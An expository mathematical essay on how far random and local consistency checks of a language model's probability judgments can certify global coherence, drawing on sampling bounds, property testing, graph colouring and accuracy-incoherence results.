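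The standard guarantee for random samples comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose a program draws $m$ groups independently at random and finds that a share $\hat r$ of them fail. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the failure rate $r$ over all the groups satisfies

$$r\le \hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 checks and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.012. If no check fails, a sharper bound puts $r$ at no more than $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, or about $3/m$. Ten thousand clean checks on pairs therefore show that the failure rate is below 0.03%, which still allows about 150 bad pairs among a thousand statements. The bound does not depend on the size of the whole set, so the same sample would give the same rate for a million statements, which would allow about 150 million bad pairs.

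The guarantee holds only if the model's answers do not depend on which groups the program draws. It does not cover checks used in training, because training changes the model until it passes them. A version that covers every model that training might produce replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of possible models. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, $\ln N$ is about 11 billion, so a margin of one percentage point would require more than 50 trillion checks. Drawing fresh groups after training avoids this problem.

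Even a fresh sample supports conclusions only about groups of statements drawn in the same way. Passing checks on negation doesn't guarantee transitivity, and finding that pairs are consistent doesn't guarantee that triples are. The draws must also be independent. If a program picks 100 statements and checks all 4,950 of their pairs, one bad statement can affect 99 of the results, so the sample is much less informative than 4,950 independent checks would be.

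### Tolerances add up

The differences that local checks tolerate can add up along a chain of paraphrases, and a longer chain allows a larger total gap. Suppose a developer accepts a difference of up to 0.05 between the credences in a statement and its paraphrase. Eleven successive paraphrases could then have credences that rise from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. All ten neighbouring pairs pass, but the first and last statements mean the same and differ by 0.5. If each ticket pays 1 when its statement is true, a bettor who buys a ticket on the first and sells one on the last makes 0.5, ten times what any neighbouring pair allows.

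If each step were equally likely to go up or down, the typical gap between the ends would be only about $0.05\times\sqrt{10}\approx0.16$. But if the steps drift steadily in one direction, for instance because each paraphrase sounds a little more confident, the changes add up in full. Keeping the ends within 0.05 of each other would require a tolerance of 0.005 for each check, which may be smaller than the noise.

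Dragonevskiy proves a similar bound for chains of reasoning, extending a theorem of the logician Ernest Adams. Each of $n$ steps draws a conclusion from the previous one and at most $m$ further premises, each with a credence of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the check allows an error of $\tau$ at each step, then

$$1-c(\psi_n)\le 1-c(\psi_0)+n(m\varepsilon+\tau),$$

where $\psi_0$ is the starting claim and $\psi_n$ the last conclusion. For example, take a starting credence of 98%, one further premise per step at 99%, and a tolerance of 0.01. After ten steps, the model may give the conclusion as little as 78%. Half of the 20-point drop reflects genuine doubt about the premises, and the other half comes from the tolerance. After 49 steps, the bound allows any credence at all.

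### Where a few small checks are enough

Local checks give much stronger guarantees when a model answers every question of a suitable kind. Suppose a model predicts, for each of the roughly one million groups that can be formed from 20 senators, whether an odd number of its members will vote for a bill. If the answers come from one voting pattern, they obey the following rule. For any two groups S and T, let U be the group of senators who belong to exactly one of them. The number of yes votes in U is odd exactly when the number is odd in one of S and T and even in the other.

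Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test that picks S and T at random and checks this rule. It tests whether a function is linear, meaning that $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$ with addition modulo 2. *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs* states that a function that passes with probability at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of inputs. If 1,000 random tests all pass, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If so, one voting pattern matches at least 99.7% of the million answers, although the program has checked only 1,000 of about half a trillion pairs of groups.

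A bettor could still choose questions the model gets wrong, but here a program can correct the answers. To answer a question about any group S, the program picks a random group R. It asks the model about R and about the senators who belong to exactly one of S and R, then combines the two answers. Each of these questions is random when taken by itself, so the model's average error rate applies, and each answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) state that the combined answer is right with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$ for every S, including any the bettor chooses. Repeating this with new random groups and taking the majority answer makes errors even rarer.

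Rankings have a similar guarantee if the agent compares every pair without ties. If there are no cyclic triples, there are no longer cycles either, and if there are only a few, some ranking agrees with nearly all the comparisons. Fox and Sudakov (2008) prove in *Unavoidable patterns* that if $n$ options have $t$ cyclic triples, reversing at most $27\sqrt{nt}$ comparisons removes every cycle.

For a thousand options, the method of Ailon, Charikar and Newman gives a better bound. It builds a ranking by repeatedly splitting the options around one of them. Each comparison that the ranking contradicts belongs to a different cyclic triple, so if there are $t$ cyclic triples, reversing at most $t$ comparisons makes them all fit the ranking. If 100,000 random triples contain no cycle, then with 95% confidence at most about 5,000 of all the triples are cyclic, and some ranking fits at least 99% of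 the comparisons.

The proportion of comparisons that contradict even the best ranking can be much larger than the proportion of triples that are cyclic. One version of Fox and Sudakov's example has 990 options in 15 blocks, where every option in a higher block beats every option in a lower one. Each block has three parts of 22 options, where the first part beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Only about 0.1% of all triples are cyclic, but no ranking fits more than 98.5% of the comparisons.

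Numerical credences have a guarantee too. Suppose a model gives a credence for every event, and whenever A and B exclude each other, its credence in "A or B" is within $\Delta$ of the sum of its credences in A and B. Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016) note in *Approximate Modularity Revisited* that the credence in an event can then differ from the sum of the credences in its $s$ parts by up to $(s-1)\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 0.01, the credences for ten rival candidates, one of whom must win, could add up to 1.09.

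But Nigel Kalton and James Roberts proved in 1983 that all the credences lie within a fixed multiple of $\Delta$ of values that add up exactly, however many events there are. *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) shows that a multiple of 18.71 is enough. The multiple cannot be lower than 3. Some of the values that add up exactly may be slightly negative. Removing the negative values and rescaling the total to 1 at most triples the distance from the credences, so the guaranteed profit is at most about $56\Delta$.

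The proof cuts events up and reassembles them. Let $M$ be the largest error, and collect many events whose credences are too high by nearly $M$. Cut each event into four pieces, and join the pieces into a third as many events. The total error stays the same apart from a few multiples of $\Delta$, so the credences of the new events would be too high by about $3M$ on average. No credence can be too high by more than $M$, so $M$ must be at most a fixed multiple of $\Delta$. The hard part is choosing the pieces so that those joined together don't overlap.

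This theorem requires every pair of mutually exclusive events to pass, so a random sample with no failures is not enough. Each check involves only three credences, but checking every pair soon becomes unmanageable because ten possible outcomes produce 28,501 pairs and twenty produce about 1.7 billion.

### Where small checks can miss almost everything

When the questions are sparse, every small part of the answers can be consistent while the whole is badly inconsistent. Suppose a model is asked about many pairs of meetings at a three-day conference, and each time it says that the two meetings are on different days. Its answers can all be true only if every meeting can be given a day so that the two meetings in each pair fall on different days. This is the same as colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that linked points differ, where the points are meetings, the links are pairs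 and the colours are days.

Erdős (1962), in *On Circuits and Subgraphs of Chromatic Graphs*, proved that a schedule can need far more than three days even when three are enough for every small part of it. In his graphs, the points correspond to meetings and the colours to days. For any number $k$, there are large graphs that need $k$ colours, although three are enough for every part that contains at most a certain fixed share of the points. With $k=100$, 99 days would be too few for all the meetings.

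The proof uses random graphs. If some part of a graph needs a fourth colour, then in a smallest such part every point has at least three links, because a point with only two could take a colour its neighbours don't use. Such a part with $s$ points therefore has at least $3s/2$ links, which small parts of a sparse random graph almost never have. But the whole graph contains no large set of points without links between them, so it needs many colours. *Local And Global Colorability of Graphs* (2014) shows that a random graph with $n$ points and $kn$ links usually needs more than $k/\log k$ colours, while three are enough for every part with up to about $n/k^3$ points.

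Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan, in *A Lower Bound for Testing 3-Colorability in Bounded-degree Graphs*, show that a graph can be almost as inconsistent as possible even when all its small parts are consistent. Every graph can be coloured with three colours so that at most a third of the links break, because a random colouring breaks a third on average. They construct graphs with a limited number of links per point in which every colouring breaks nearly a third of the links, yet any part with less than a fixed share of the points can be coloured without breaking any. A test that never rejects a colourable graph must therefore examine a number of links proportional to the size of the graph. They prove the same for tests that may sometimes err in either direction, if those tests must detect graphs in which every colouring breaks at least some small fixed share of the links.

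These results hold whether or not P equals NP, because the tests fail for lack of information, however much computing time they have. By contrast, a polynomial-time algorithm by Alan Frieze and Mark Jerrum, which reads the whole graph, can distinguish colourable graphs from those in which every colouring breaks more than a fifth of the links.

Bogdanov and colleagues base part of their proof on the kind of parity question used in Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test. In terms of senators, each question is whether an odd number of three particular senators will vote yes. The number of questions is a fixed multiple of the number of senators, and the triples are chosen so that any answers to a small enough share of the questions fit some voting pattern. Suppose one model answers according to a real voting pattern and another answers each question by tossing a coin. A test that reads only a small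 share of the answers cannot distinguish the two models, even though no voting pattern fits many more than half of the second model's answers. If the test could include questions about groups of every size, a few checks of three answers each would detect the random answers, because each check would fail half the time.

Density makes a similar difference to colouring. When a graph links a fixed share of all pairs, the number of queries needed depends on the required precision but not on the graph's size. For sparse graphs, *Quantum property testing in sparse directed graphs* (2024) proves that even a quantum computer needs a number of queries proportional to the graph's size.

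*Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model* (2026) extends the result to cycles like those in preferences. It covers sparse networks of arrows that a test can follow only forwards. Telling whether such a network is close to having no cycles or clearly further away takes a number of queries proportional to its size. Fox and Sudakov's guarantee therefore has no general counterpart when most comparisons are missing.

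A model's statements are probably sparse in this sense, since each is logically related to only a few others. However, real topics form clusters, unlike the random graphs in these proofs. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show how often language models' answers contain such conflicts.

### Mixtures, adversaries and larger groups

One remedy is to draw checks at random from many types of relation, so that a model can't improve on one rule while getting worse on another unnoticed. But the average can hide failures in a rare type. If a type makes up 1% of the checks and the overall failure rate is 0.03%, checks of that type could fail up to 3% of the time. Sampling each type separately would reveal this, but only for types that the developer has thought of.

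An adversary that searches for violations addresses the worst case directly. Any conflict it finds is conclusive, but a failed search may only mean that the adversary was too weak. Dragonevskiy's learned bettor chose among eight candidate pairs, whereas a thousand statements contain about $2.6\times10^{23}$ groups of ten. With that many groups to search, an adversary needs clues about where to look, such as shared vocabulary or an unusually high total.

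Larger groups catch more errors per check. The parity test can compare $k$ random groups of senators with the one group that their answers determine, where $k$ is even. If the answers differ from every voting pattern on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, the check fails with probability at least

$$\tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{k-1}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$, this is 1% for the original test ($k=2$) and about 8% for $k=10$. The longer check uses 11 answers instead of three, so it finds about twice as many failures per answer. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) uses such longer checks to design tests that still work when an adversary erases answers during the test.

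Large random groups are much less useful when a conflict needs a particular set of statements. If we draw 100 statements at random from 1,000, the group includes any given three about once in a thousand draws, and any given ten about once in 15 billion. Choosing groups by topic greatly improves these odds, but for graphs like Erdős's, a conflict still can't appear until a group includes a fixed share of all the points.

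### When small incoherence costs little

Local checks would be more reassuring if the incoherence they miss did little harm. Dies and colleagues found that the distances from coherence for pairs of statements were small, though almost never zero. But each distance averages over nine probabilities, so a value of 0.05 could come from a single probability that is off by 0.15.

De Bona and Staffel (2017) show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that, for suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy, some ways of becoming less incoherent improve accuracy whatever happens. In the election example, lowering the credence for each party from 60% to 55% improves the Brier score in every outcome, even though the credences are still incoherent.

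A change that reduces incoherence can improve or worsen accuracy, depending on its direction. Credences of 100% and 10% are also less incoherent than 60% and 60%, because they total 110% rather than 120%, but they score far worse on accuracy if the second party wins. De Bona and Staffel therefore describe the aims of accuracy and coherence as compatible but not equivalent.

Moving to the nearest coherent credences always improves the total Brier score. Dragonevskiy proves that the same holds for the nearest credences that satisfy any chosen set of valid rules, even if they are still incoherent overall. ArbitrageForecaster's negation correction made forecasts less accurate, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns the total score for all the statements in the correction, while ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the answer to the original question. For example, if a model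 gives a true statement 90% and its negation 30%, the nearest coherent credences are 80% and 20%. The total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the error on the original statement rises from 0.01 to 0.04. ArbitrageForecaster also averages log-odds, so its corrected credences aren't the nearest ones in the theorem's sense.

Small incoherence also limits how much a bettor can be sure of winning from a model. At the average profit that Andrews and Sarkar measured for GPT-OSS-120B, a bettor who could stake at most $100 in total would be guaranteed only 21 cents.

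This protection depends on the limit, because small losses add up when bets repeat. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a model whose current forecast differs by $D$ from the average forecast it expects to make after seeing new evidence. The best sequence of bets takes $D/(1+D)$ of the agent's wealth. If a model forecasts 60% today but expects to forecast 50% on average tomorrow, $D$ is 0.1 and the agent loses about 9%. With $D=0.01$, the agent loses about 1%, but a hundred such losses would leave it with 37% of its original wealth.

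Small errors in the credences can also produce large errors in quantities calculated from them. Suppose the coherent credences are 2% that a bank will fail and 1% that it will fail and receive a government rescue. The chance of a rescue if the bank fails is then 50%. An error of one percentage point in the second credence could change that chance to 0% or 100%.
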